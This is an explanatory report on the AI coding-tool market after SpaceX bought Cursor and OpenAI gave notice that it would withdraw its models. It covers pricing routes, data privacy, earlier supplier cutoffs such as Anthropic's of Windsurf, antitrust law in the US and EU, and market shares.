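The old Pro plan includes $20 of usage of other companies' models at API prices, according to the forum thread *Question about First-party models pool limits*. With managed access, the developer pays $20 for the plan and $140 for the remaining usage. A developer who uses their own key leaves that allowance unused and pays OpenAI the full $160.

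On Premium, the two routes cost the same because there is no allowance to lose. The team pays $5.50 more on either route (22 million tokens at $0.25 per million). Using your own key therefore saves no money on the new plans.

Caching can greatly change these totals, because an agent resends much of the same code on every round trip. If 80% of the input came from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, the model would cost $88 instead of $160. The team would still pay the full $5.50, since the Token Rate doesn't fall for cached tokens.

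The choice of model affects the cost more than the choice of route. Grok 4.6 starts at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to tbreak, so the same month of work would cost $52 at those prices. If the work fits within Premium's weekly allowance for Grok and Composer, the developer pays only the $30 subscription. That is hard to predict because SpaceX describes the allowance only as four times that of Plus. Still, the difference between $30 for Grok and $190 for GPT gives customers a strong reason to try Grok first.

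### Who receives a developer's code?

When a developer picks an OpenAI model, at least two companies receive the code. SpaceX gets it first, followed by OpenAI or a partner that hosts the model. If the developer picks Grok or Composer, the code may not go to a second model maker, but SpaceX may still use outside hosting companies.

When people use their own OpenAI key, their requests still pass through SpaceX's servers. Only the billing goes directly through OpenAI, although Tom's Guide wrote that the requests would too. Cursor says that each request includes the key and that it doesn't keep the key afterwards.

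The main protection is a setting called Privacy Mode. When it is on, SpaceX promises not to use the customer's code for training. Cornelißen reports that it is on by default for teams and that administrators can make it compulsory. Even with Privacy Mode on, the model's maker still receives the prompts and code. The promise doesn't apply when Privacy Mode is off, and Cursor had already trained Composer on its users' data.

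Using its own API keys can weaken a team's privacy, because Cursor's zero-data-retention policy, under which model makers don't keep requests, doesn't cover requests made with those keys. The model maker's own terms apply instead, and Cursor advises teams that rely on zero retention to use its built-in models. If OpenAI had cut off access, such a team would have had to choose between OpenAI's models and Cursor's guarantee, unless it arranged a similar guarantee with OpenAI directly.

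The promise about training seems to have stayed in place after the purchase. Cursor made much the same promise before SpaceX owned it, though it allowed itself to store some code for extra features. However, the data would now benefit SpaceX, which also trains Grok. Cornelißen notes that the renaming announcement did not say whether customers' contracts had changed, and advises teams to check who their contract is with and which subcontractors handle their data.

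The December agreement probably adds little protection for the code customers send in, because neither company has said that the agreement's new limits cover it. Customers still depend on Privacy Mode and their own contracts to protect that code.

### What can a cautious team do?

The most urgent job is to replace @Cursor with @Build by 7 December, because SpaceX has not said what will happen to messages that still use @Cursor. Cornelißen suggests searching issue templates, Slack workflows, bots and internal guides for the old name. Scripts that start the agent from the command line should keep working.

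A team can keep much of its setup outside the tool. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) recommends keeping instructions in the project's own files, such as AGENTS.md, a plain text file that several coding agents read. For the online shop, that file might explain how to run the checkout tests and where the tax rules are. A team that had done this by August could have moved to Codex without rewriting its instructions. Connections to outside tools are harder to move because each agent has its own configuration format, even though many agents support the same standard for these connections, MCP (Model Context Protocol).

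The terminal tool can import settings from Claude Code, including permissions and environment variables. Those variables may contain passwords or keys, so users should review them before the import and check the permissions afterwards.

A team should also know how well a second model handles its work. During the 12 weeks that Cursor's customers went without GPT-6, those who had tested only GPT had to find a replacement or wait. A simple test is to restore the broken code for 20 bugs that the team has already fixed and ask two models to fix them. The team can then compare how many tests pass, what each model cost and how long people spent correcting its work. It should also try its fallback route before a shutoff, because the developers who got errors in November 2025 had valid keys.

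Customers have reason to ask for notice in a contract, because Cursor could have ended access before OpenAI's 76 days were up. A large customer could ask SpaceX to pass on any supplier's notice within a few days, to refund prepaid fees if a named model disappears, and to let it leave if the toolmaker gets a new owner, much as OpenAI did. However, no toolmaker can promise more notice than its suppliers give it. Small teams on standard plans have little power to negotiate, so paying monthly protects them better than paying annually.

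Prepaid credit is less risky than an annual plan if one supplier leaves, because the credit lasts a year and pays for any company's model in Grok Build. Money in an OpenAI account pays only for OpenAI's services.

Customers on the old plans would do well to review a month of their usage before switching, because the move to the X Subscription is final. According to Cornelißen, even SpaceX's support staff can't reverse it. If nearly all of a team's usage went to Grok and Composer, the new plan may be cheaper, since SpaceX promises at least twice as much coding use of those models as the comparable old plan gave. A team that relies on GPT or Claude would lose its monthly allowance, and every request to those models would draw on its credit. If it does switch, it can control its spending by setting a monthly limit at the start and leaving automatic top-ups off.

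## When can an AI company cut off a coding tool that a rival has bought?

An AI company can usually cut off a coding tool that a rival has bought whenever its contract allows. Competition law in the United States and the European Union seldom requires a company to supply a rival, and OpenAI's share of the market was probably too small for the exceptions to apply. Anthropic set a precedent in 2025 when it cut off most of the Claude supply to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was trying to buy.

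### How Anthropic cut off Windsurf

Windsurf, like Cursor, was a code editor that offered models from several companies. OpenAI's plan to buy it for a reported $3 billion became public in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Anthropic began by withholding its new models from Windsurf, as OpenAI later did with Cursor. TechCrunch's *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models* reported that when Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May, Cursor and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access from the first day but Windsurf did not. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was cutting the company's direct access to older Claude models too. According to Windsurf's account, now on its later owner's website as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Anthropic gave less than a week's notice that it would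 cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other companies that host the models, but not enough. It removed Claude from its free plan and trials, except for users who brought their own API keys, and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute at a quarter off. Paying users kept Claude 3.x but might face shortages. Ronald Mannak, a startup founder who had used Windsurf since late 2024, told TechCrunch that he had switched to Cursor because it made Claude 4 easier to use.

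Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was saving its limited capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Days later, co-founder Jared Kaplan said more bluntly that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) took Kaplan's remark as confirmation that the expected purchase was the main reason. The capacity shortage may have been real, but Anthropic still chose which customers would get less.

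OpenAI never bought Windsurf. Its exclusive negotiating period expired, Google hired the founders in a $2.4 billion deal, and the startup Cognition agreed on 14 July to buy the rest. VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin* quotes Windsurf's interim chief executive as saying "we're friends with Anthropic again". By 16 July, six weeks after the cutoff, all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic thus restored access after its rival's purchase fell through, whereas OpenAI reached terms with a rival that still owns the coding tool.

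### Other cutoffs, compared with Cursor

On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Its spokesperson said that OpenAI's staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of Anthropic's terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

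In January 2026, staff at xAI found that Claude had stopped responding inside Cursor. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told them in a memo that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major competitors. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* says the staff were using Claude to speed up their own development work. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) says xAI was using Cursor to help train and test its model. The memo quoted by VentureBeat does not show which account is right.

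That same week, Anthropic stopped OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, from running on Claude subscriptions. OpenCode had disguised its requests as coming from Claude Code, which let people run an agent all night for a flat fee of up to $200 a month. One user estimated that a month of such use could cost more than $1,000 through the API. Anthropic said it acted because of bugs in other companies' harnesses that it could not diagnose, but many developers suspected that the reason was cost.

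| Case | Trigger | Notice | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | OpenAI's expected purchase | Under a week | Limited capacity; no wish to sell to OpenAI | Direct access back for paying users in six weeks |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI staff's use of Claude Code | None reported | Breach of terms | Access only for benchmarking and safety tests |
| xAI, January 2026 | xAI staff's use of Claude in Cursor | None reported | Policy on major competitors, according to Cursor | Staff lost access |
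| OpenCode, January 2026 | Disguised use of subscriptions | None reported | Bugs and unusual traffic | API access still allowed, at a price per token |
| Cursor, August 2026 | SpaceX's completed purchase | 76 days | Distrust of Musk's companies | Access continued; new agreement in December |

OpenAI treated Cursor's users better than Anthropic had treated Windsurf's. It gave more than ten times as much notice and waited until the sale was complete, whereas Anthropic acted on reports of a deal that later collapsed.

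AI companies don't always cut off a tool that a rival has bought, though. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought it, perhaps because Anthropic needed SpaceX's computing power. By May 2026 Anthropic was renting all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 GPUs, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

### Could SpaceX have sued in the United States?

No US or EU court or regulator appears to have commented on OpenAI's notice, so the general rules are the best guide. In the US, companies may normally choose their customers. The FTC, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, tells retailers that a supplier typically doesn't break antitrust law by cutting them off.

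*The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022), an article in the Yale Law Journal, describes two limits on a company's freedom to refuse to deal. The company must make the decision independently of its competitors. And a dominant company may not monopolise a market through a refusal to deal that makes its rivals less able to compete.

The main example of an unlawful refusal is *Aspen Skiing*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. A company that ran three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The Court saw this as a sign that the company was willing to give up short-term profits to weaken a competitor.

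The Court kept that exception narrow in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), writing that *Aspen Skiing* was "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Telecoms law required Verizon to share its New York telephone network with competitors. A customer of one competitor sued, alleging that Verizon had filled competitors' orders late or not at all. The Court rejected the antitrust claim because Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily and did not sell the disputed services to the public.

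OpenAI's notice looks more like *Aspen Skiing* than *Trinko* in some ways. OpenAI had supplied Cursor voluntarily for years, it sold the same models to the public, and it was ready to give up a large customer. But it would still have sold its models at list price to developers using their own keys in Cursor. It is unknown whether it would have sold to SpaceX itself on those terms.

The claim would probably fail before a court got that far, because SpaceX would first have to show that OpenAI had monopoly power or was close to getting it. US courts rarely find monopoly power when a company has less than half the market. Brookings cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise market for language models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In coding tools, OpenAI's Codex had less than 30% of the market, since GitHub Copilot, Claude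 Code and Cursor together had more than 70%, according to the market research firm CB Insights.

Even a monopolist can stop supplying a competitor if it has what the FTC calls "a legitimate business reason". OpenAI could cite Musk's sworn admission that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models. SpaceX would answer that nobody had accused Cursor of anything. A court would then have to decide whether a buyer's past conduct is a legitimate reason.

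Some lower courts have also required companies to share an "essential facility", which competitors need and cannot get elsewhere. The doctrine would not fit Cursor well, since Cursor had other suppliers, and the Supreme Court has never adopted it. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) quotes Truell as saying that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", but antitrust law does not protect that expectation on its own.

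US law protects a toolmaker least when several large suppliers act the same way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held 88% of the market in the Menlo estimate, and all three companies' terms prohibit using their services to develop competing models. If each refused to supply the same toolmaker for its own reasons, the toolmaker would lose most of the leading models, but it might have no case unless the three had agreed to refuse or one of them was a monopolist.

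### Would EU law have been stricter?

Cutting off Cursor might have been illegal under EU competition law, but only if OpenAI was dominant. Under the European Commission's guidance, dominance is unlikely below a market share of 40%. The Menlo figure is not specific to Europe, so OpenAI's share there could be higher.

If OpenAI was dominant, the outcome would depend on which of two tests a court used. The older one comes from *Bronner* (1998), where a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is unlawful only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable. Cursor would almost certainly fail this test, because OpenAI's models were, by Truell's count, only a small part of its traffic.

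The newer test is easier to meet. In 2018 the energy group Enel asked Google to make its JuicePass app, which finds charging stations for electric cars, work with Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million (SCL, *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform*, 2025). Google argued that JuicePass was doing well without Android Auto, but in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the refusal could still be unlawful. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025) explains that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company built its platform partly for others to use.

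OpenAI's API seems to fit that description, since OpenAI sells it to other companies to build on. Noerr's *Easier access to non-essential digital platforms and other facilities* adds that existing third-party access is a sign of such a platform. But the JuicePass dispute was over whether Google had to make two products work together, while Cursor was buying a model's answers, which is closer to ordinary supply. *Landmark Judgment in Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, a scholarly analysis, says it is unclear how courts should decide whether a company built a platform for others. So the two sides could argue over which test applies, and under the newer one SpaceX would still have to show harm to competition.

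OpenAI might also have a defence. The Court accepted that a company may refuse to open its platform if doing so would compromise the platform's security or integrity, according to the press release reprinted in IEU Monitoring's *EU Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). OpenAI could cite Astra's hacking abilities, but that argument is weaker since it began selling Astra to API customers in general. The defence applies less well to distillation, which threatens OpenAI's business more than its platform's security.

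### Why the EU Data Act would not have helped

The EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, lets a customer start switching cloud providers with no more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. It must keep the service running in the meantime and let the customer take its data. From January 2027, the old provider may not charge for the switch.

These rules help customers switch providers but don't protect customers whose provider drops them, as Constantin pointed out the day after OpenAI's notice. Suppose a German company wants to move from Grok Build to Codex. If Grok Build counts as a cloud service under the Act, SpaceX has to help the company move its data. The rules wouldn't have helped the same company when OpenAI planned to leave Cursor, because it had no contract with OpenAI for those models and its own provider, SpaceX, was still serving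 it. SpaceX was OpenAI's customer, but the switching rules don't give a customer the right to stay with a provider.

The help they offer would also have been of little use. A team's code and instructions were already on its own computers or with Cursor, and exporting data could not replace the model it was about to lose.

### Should suppliers be free to refuse?

The best argument for this freedom is that a supplier that waits for proof may not be able to undo the harm. If SpaceX trained Grok on Astra's answers, OpenAI might never find out. If a criminal used a badly monitored tool to attack a hospital, suspending the account afterwards would not help the patients. A duty to supply would also be hard to enforce. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court worried about judges having to settle endless technical disputes. If OpenAI had such a duty, a judge might have to decide which new models SpaceX must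 get, how soon and at what price.

But a supplier can often protect itself without cutting off all access. Anthropic let OpenAI keep access for safety tests, and in December OpenAI accepted tighter limits on outputs instead of a shutoff. Broad terms of service also make it easy to present ordinary competition as a breach. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", and Brookings notes that this could cover Cursor, since Anthropic sells Claude Code. Evidence of misuse is therefore a better test than the wording of the terms. OpenAI had some evidence of misuse by xAI, but Anthropic did not publicly accuse Windsurf of any.

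On the other side, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, compare AI models to railways and telephone networks, which had to serve everyone on equal terms. Most AI startups can't afford to train their own models, so they depend on companies that may later compete with them. Ramzanali and Wheeler want laws that stop model makers from cutting off customers for competing in other areas. The EU's Digital Markets Act already has similar rules for large platforms, but they report that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI.

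The usual reply is that models are easier to replace than railways. Brookings argues that a refusal can destroy a rival only if the rival has no other supplier, and that toolmakers can use other leading models or cheap open ones from China. Windsurf and Cursor both survived. But Mannak stopped using Windsurf over a single model, so a toolmaker can lose customers even when it has good substitutes.

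A fairness rule might not have stopped OpenAI. Brookings favours a ban on unreasonable discrimination between "similarly situated" customers, and OpenAI could say that the owner of Grok is in a different situation from an independent startup. The stricter rule that Ramzanali and Wheeler propose would probably have stopped Anthropic in 2025, because Kaplan openly gave OpenAI's expected ownership as the reason. In Cursor's case, the outcome would depend on whether a court believed OpenAI's distrust was genuine.

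A minimum notice period would be a more modest rule and would help users more. Windsurf had less than a week to find new capacity, while Cursor's customers had time to test another model or set up their own keys. Suppliers could still end service after giving notice, or suspend it immediately if they had evidence of serious misuse.

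## What does the reversal do to competition among AI coding tools?

The agreement denies Codex an advantage over Grok Build but probably leaves the market ranking mostly unchanged. By late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code was the clear leader. Codex was growing fastest, and Cursor was losing ground among developers even as its revenue rose. The figures below all predate 2 December, so any effect of the agreement on market shares can only be inferred.

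### Where the tools stood before the agreement

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) provides the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison. Between May and July, JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide about the tools they used at work. The company makes code editors and sells its own AI tools, so it competes with every product in the table.

| Tool | Maker | Earlier share of developers | Share in May–July 2026 |
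|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 18% (January) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | 29% (a year earlier) | 21% |
| Codex | OpenAI | 3% (January) | 16% |
| Cursor | Anysphere, later SpaceX | 18% (January) | 12% |
| Antigravity | Google | About the same (January) | 6% |

The shares overlap because many developers use more than one tool. The January figures also seem to come from a different JetBrains survey, so a change of a point or two means little. Cursor's share fell by more than that, and OpenAI's notice can't have caused the fall, since the survey ended a month before the notice. Cursor's share fell most steeply in China, from 28% to 16%.

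The AI labs' own coding agents also lead in spending. Companies were spending $34 billion a year on AI coding by September, according to *2026* (2026), an annual report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The labs' agents took $24 billion of that, up from $1 billion a year earlier, and the rest of the market took about $10 billion. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, identifies the labs' agents as Claude Code and Codex, and names Cursor, Cognition and Factory among the leaders of the rest. Sales by those other companies almost tripled in a year, but their share of the market fell from more than three quarters to about 30%.

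Menlo Ventures' rankings warrant some caution because the firm has invested in Anthropic. Its estimate combines its own count of the market with a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers. 岳 (2026), in the Chinese news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, dates the survey to 8–26 September and explains that the totals are annualised.

Cursor's revenue looks healthier than its share of developers. SpaceX recorded $608 million from Cursor for the 48 days between the purchase and the end of September, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year, up from $2.7 billion in the spring. A smaller share of developers was presumably spending much more per person, because an agent that works for hours uses far more text than someone asking questions. Even if all of that money had come from companies, Cursor would have had only about 14% of Menlo's $34 billion.

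字母榜's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites an estimate by the data firm TickerTrends that Claude Code's annualised revenue was $15.1 billion on 10 August, up from about $2.5 billion in February. Subtracting this from Menlo's $24 billion would leave roughly $9 billion for Codex, but the two estimates use different methods and different months. By then Codex was growing faster, with TickerTrends estimating growth of 20.8% over the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 5.2% for Claude Code.

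OpenAI's user counts for Codex are harder to interpret. Its head of Codex said in August that the product had passed 20 million active users, up from fewer than 1 million in February. But 董 shows in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that OpenAI's July count of 8 million combined Codex with ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks launched days earlier. The August figure probably combines them too, so it is probably not a count of programmers alone.

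Microsoft publishes less comparable data on GitHub Copilot. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October that customers' use of credits for GitHub's agent features had more than doubled. That measures growth in paid agent work, not subscribers. Menlo attributes 96% of coding spending to "AI-native" companies, which would leave 4%, about $1.4 billion, for established software firms, presumably including Microsoft.

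Claude Code is even further ahead in a count of finished work. In August, Amplifying (2026) sampled the 600 most recent public pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) on GitHub. It found Claude Code's label on 18% of them, and a label from any agent, including Claude Code, on 21%. This count misses private code and any agent that doesn't label its work, so it may overstate the gap.

Google is weak in coding tools and has also lost ground as a supplier of models. Menlo estimates that Google's share of what companies spend on models through APIs fell from 21% to 9% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%. By this measure, Anthropic now has more than the half of the market that US courts usually look for in a monopoly case, while OpenAI is still well short of it.

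### How the same companies supply, buy from and compete with each other

According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*, the biggest AI companies are increasingly one another's investors, suppliers and customers, often all at once. Grok Build is involved in several such relationships.

| Seller | Buyer | What it sells | Where the two compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SpaceX | GPT models for Grok Build | GPT and Grok; Codex and Grok Build |
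| Anthropic | SpaceX | Claude models for Grok Build | Claude and Grok; Claude Code and Grok Build |
| Google | SpaceX | Gemini models for Grok Build | Gemini and Grok; Antigravity and Grok Build |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | Computing capacity | As above |
| SpaceX | Google | Computing capacity | As above |

A company sells to a rival when the sale is worth more than the harm the rival can do with what it buys. SpaceX had enormous data centres but too few Grok users to keep them busy, so renting the idle chips to Anthropic made sense even though Claude competes with Grok. Anthropic was short of capacity, and renting from a rival was better than turning customers away.

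Under these arrangements, some of the money SpaceX pays Anthropic can return to SpaceX. When a developer uses Claude in Grok Build, the developer pays SpaceX, SpaceX pays Anthropic, and Anthropic pays SpaceX rent on the data centre where Claude may be running. SpaceX can therefore earn something from Claude even when developers choose it over Grok. But if the rent is a fixed monthly sum, extra use of Claude doesn't increase it until Anthropic needs more space.

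By May, Anthropic was already renting all of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's data centres. Axios reported that Anthropic and Google were each expected to spend billions of dollars on SpaceX's capacity. Reflection, a startup that develops open models, signed a smaller agreement that gives an idea of how SpaceX writes such contracts. The startup agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, after an initial period in which its use builds up. At the full rate for all 42 months, that would be $6.3 billion, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic's and Google's terms may be quite different.

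*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue in SpaceX's AI segment, which includes the computing leases, Grok and X, rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. Cursor's $608 million accounts for only about an eighth of the $5 billion increase, and the leases probably account for most of the rest.

That makes SpaceX dependent on its tenants too. In October Nadella seemed to mock cloud companies with "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you", and said this was not a business. Microsoft sells cloud services too, and Nadella was defending its slower approach, but SpaceX would have to find someone else to fill a very large data centre if Anthropic left.

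### Why did Anthropic promise Cursor more capacity?

Hours after OpenAI's notice in August, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor. Shah and Kalia reported no amount or date for the increase.

IDC suggested that Anthropic supported Cursor because of its relationship with SpaceX. IDC contrasted Cursor with Windsurf, which lost most of its access to Claude when OpenAI tried to buy it. If Anthropic normally cuts off tools that a rival takes over, its access to SpaceX's data centres could plausibly explain why it treated Cursor differently.

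Two other facts support IDC. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped xAI's staff from using Claude inside Cursor, but by August, after becoming a large tenant of the same company, it was offering Cursor more. Google also rents from SpaceX, and its models stayed in Cursor too. Only OpenAI gave notice, and neither Axios nor Gerut names it as a tenant. But three companies are too few to prove a pattern, and blocking a rival's engineers is different from refusing to serve a coding tool's customers.

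Anthropic rents a data centre from SpaceX and may have feared that SpaceX would be harder to deal with if Claude disappeared from Cursor. Or the data centre may simply have given Anthropic enough computing capacity to serve Cursor. Anthropic had cited a shortage of capacity when it cut off Windsurf in 2025.

A strong competing explanation is that Anthropic may simply have wanted to sell more. OpenAI had just announced that it would withhold its newest models from Cursor's customers, and Anthropic had the obvious replacement. Continuing the existing supply would have been enough to keep SpaceX happy, but offering more capacity makes sense if Anthropic expected more customers.

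The strength of the rival probably mattered too. Selling Claude to a tool that OpenAI owned would have helped Anthropic's most dangerous competitor, whereas Grok was far behind. IDC's explanation is therefore probably part of the answer. It explains fairly well why Anthropic was willing to stay, but the chance to win OpenAI's customers better explains why Anthropic offered extra capacity and did so quickly.

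### One company's model or a choice of many?

IDC describes two ways to build a coding agent. A company can tightly couple its own model and harness, as OpenAI does with GPT and Codex and Anthropic does with Claude and Claude Code. Or it can couple them loosely, so that one harness works with models from several makers, as Cursor did.

When one company makes both the model and the coding tool, the two teams can plan together. OpenAI can train a model to use the exact search and editing tools in Codex, and the Codex team can prepare for a model months before anyone else sees it. The company also controls the cost, which matters because Claude Code and Codex customers can pay a flat subscription, and Anthropic and OpenAI can change how much use it includes.

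董 reports that in July OpenAI reset its customers' usage limits to celebrate reaching 8 million users and kept an earlier five-hour cap switched off. Earlier that month, Anthropic had raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% and extended a promotional price for one of its models within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users. A toolmaker that buys Claude or GPT by the token can't easily match such offers, because every extra request adds to its bill.

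Multi-model tools have been moving towards charging by use instead. GitHub had already adopted usage-based billing for its agent features, and SpaceX's October plans charge list price for other companies' models. The main attraction of multi-model tools is flexibility. Nadella told investors that automatic selection makes models compete for every prompt and that GitHub and Microsoft's Copilot keep customers from depending on any one model.

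A tool that can switch models can also send easy work to cheap ones. Menlo found that open models accounted for 19% of the tokens companies used but 4% of the spending. According to 岳, open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed ones. A developer could use an open model to rename a variable across a project and save Claude or GPT for a difficult bug. But relying on outside models leaves a toolmaker vulnerable if a supplier objects to its owner, as OpenAI did in August.

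JetBrains takes a third approach by letting developers choose between whole agents rather than models. Its editors include Claude's agent, Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenCode, and developers can add others, including Cursor, through a shared protocol. Each agent keeps the harness its maker built, so developers get a tightly coupled model and harness without leaving their usual editor. OpenAI followed the same idea in August when it advised Cursor users to install the Codex extension.

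Grok Build now combines the first two strategies. SpaceX can tune Grok and the harness together while selling GPT, Claude and Gemini as alternatives. The agreement preserves this choice of models, but the prices on the new plans favour Grok.

### How much does the harness matter?

The value of tight coupling depends on whether a model does better in the harness its maker built. IDC says such pairs "can produce performance and product advantages", but it gives no test results, and it calls both Codex and Cursor's harness outstanding.

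A good test would run each model in each harness on the same tasks. In this invented example, company A makes model A and harness A, company B makes model B and harness B, and each number is how many of 100 bugs that combination fixes.

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 62 |
| Model B | 58 | 66 |

Each harness fixes an average of 64 bugs across the two models, so neither is better overall, but each model fixes eight more bugs in its own maker's harness. That would support the single-maker strategy and give a developer who wants model A a reason to choose its maker's tool. If both models had done best in harness B, the result would favour a multi-model tool with an excellent harness, which Cursor's admirers believed Cursor to be.

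Comparisons from everyday use can't separate these effects. Amplifying found that humans had reviewed 45.5% of 268 merged pull requests from agents in significant projects. They had reviewed nearly all of those from Cursor and the Copilot agent, while most from Codex and Cognition's Devin were merged without review. The difference could reflect the harness, the model or the kind of team that chooses each tool.

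A model's settings can also change while its name stays the same. In July, OpenAI reduced the amount of text GPT-5.6 could take in at once in Codex from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, because the higher limit had caused unexpected billing problems. It also withdrew an experimental setting for how hard the model reasons. A test comparing GPT-5.6 in Codex and Cursor that week might partly have measured these changes.

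SpaceX's decision to move the earlier Grok Build terminal tool onto Cursor's harness is slight evidence that harnesses matter. Companies have many reasons to avoid maintaining two versions of the same software, but SpaceX evidently preferred Cursor's, which it had paid for.

### What is left of IDC's forecast?

IDC is a market research firm that sells its analysis to technology companies and their customers. In its forecast of 3 September, IDC assumed that OpenAI would leave in November. It expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex, weaken Cursor, make Cursor more dependent on Anthropic, and push SpaceX to improve Grok.

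The agreement removes the basis for the first two predictions. For about 12 weeks, developers who wanted GPT-6 had a reason to choose Codex, because Cursor's managed customers couldn't get the model. Now Grok Build has it too, so OpenAI has to win those developers over with a better harness or a lower price for Codex. Some of the developers who moved to Codex in the autumn may stay there, although the numbers are not public.

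Cursor's weakness was also temporary, at least for this generation of models. IDC noted that access through a customer's own API key could not replace managed billing, model selection and integration. Customers now get all three with OpenAI's newest models. But they have learned that a supplier can hold back a new model for months, and a company choosing a tool for the next three years may count that risk against Grok Build even if it never happens again.

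SpaceX now depends less on Anthropic, because GPT-6 is a strong substitute if Anthropic raises its prices or changes its mind about Cursor. But Anthropic accounts for 55% of API spending, so Claude is still very hard for a multi-model tool to do without.

SpaceX's promotion of Grok is the part of the forecast most likely to last. SpaceX had strong reasons to promote Grok before OpenAI gave notice, including the purchase price and the cost of buying models from rivals. It has since named the whole product after Grok and set prices that favour Grok. The August notice gave SpaceX another reason to want its own model, and that reason remains despite the agreement because supply could be in doubt again when the contract ends.

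IDC also wrote that no company had a decisive lead. Menlo's November figures make that harder to accept. Even in JetBrains' summer survey, almost twice as many developers used Claude Code as used the runner-up, GitHub Copilot. But leads in this market have not lasted long. Rojas argues that companies rarely change coding tools because they build their reviews and tests around the ones they have. The JetBrains figures suggest otherwise, since Claude Code's share doubled in about half a year and Codex's grew fivefold.

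### How good is Grok at coding?

IDC called Grok 4.6 underestimated and cited "meaningful adoption" in Cursor since its release, but gave no figure. It also acknowledged that the model lacked the reputation and production record of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

Adoption inside Cursor is weak evidence of a model's quality. Grok costs much less than GPT, and the subscription covers some Grok use. A developer may choose Grok for routine edits because it is good enough and already paid for, but still use Claude for anything difficult.

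On OpenRouter, which shows how Grok is used outside SpaceX's own product, xAI's models rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's in November 2025, but traffic to xAI's models then fell by 90%, according to Tunguz. The fall shows how badly SpaceX needed a better coding model. It doesn't measure how good the current one is, because it came before Grok 4.5 and 4.6, which SpaceX developed with Cursor's help or after buying Cursor.

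According to The Information, Musk was referring to Opus 4.7 when he compared Grok 4.5 with Anthropic's Opus in July. By September, when IDC assessed Grok 4.6, the leading model was Opus 5. Grok can therefore be a respectable coding model and still be behind the best. That may be enough for many tasks, since a model that fixes a failing test for a third of the price doesn't also need to solve the hardest bug.

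### Who gains and who loses?

Developers who want OpenAI's models in Grok Build benefit most clearly, since they no longer have to change tools or manage their own keys. The effects on the companies are less certain, and what follows is inferred from their prices and positions.

OpenAI regains a large customer and a place for its newest models in a tool that about one in eight developers used at work in the summer. Developers now have less reason to choose Codex, but the effect is probably small. Codex grew very quickly while Cursor still offered OpenAI's current models, so it evidently didn't need exclusive access to attract users.

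Anthropic loses some of the opportunity it had in the autumn, and some of the work that moved to Claude will probably move back. But Anthropic can absorb this better than anyone because it has the leading coding agent and receives more than half of API spending. Google also loses a little, though it probably had less to gain from OpenAI's absence because Gemini is in a weaker position.

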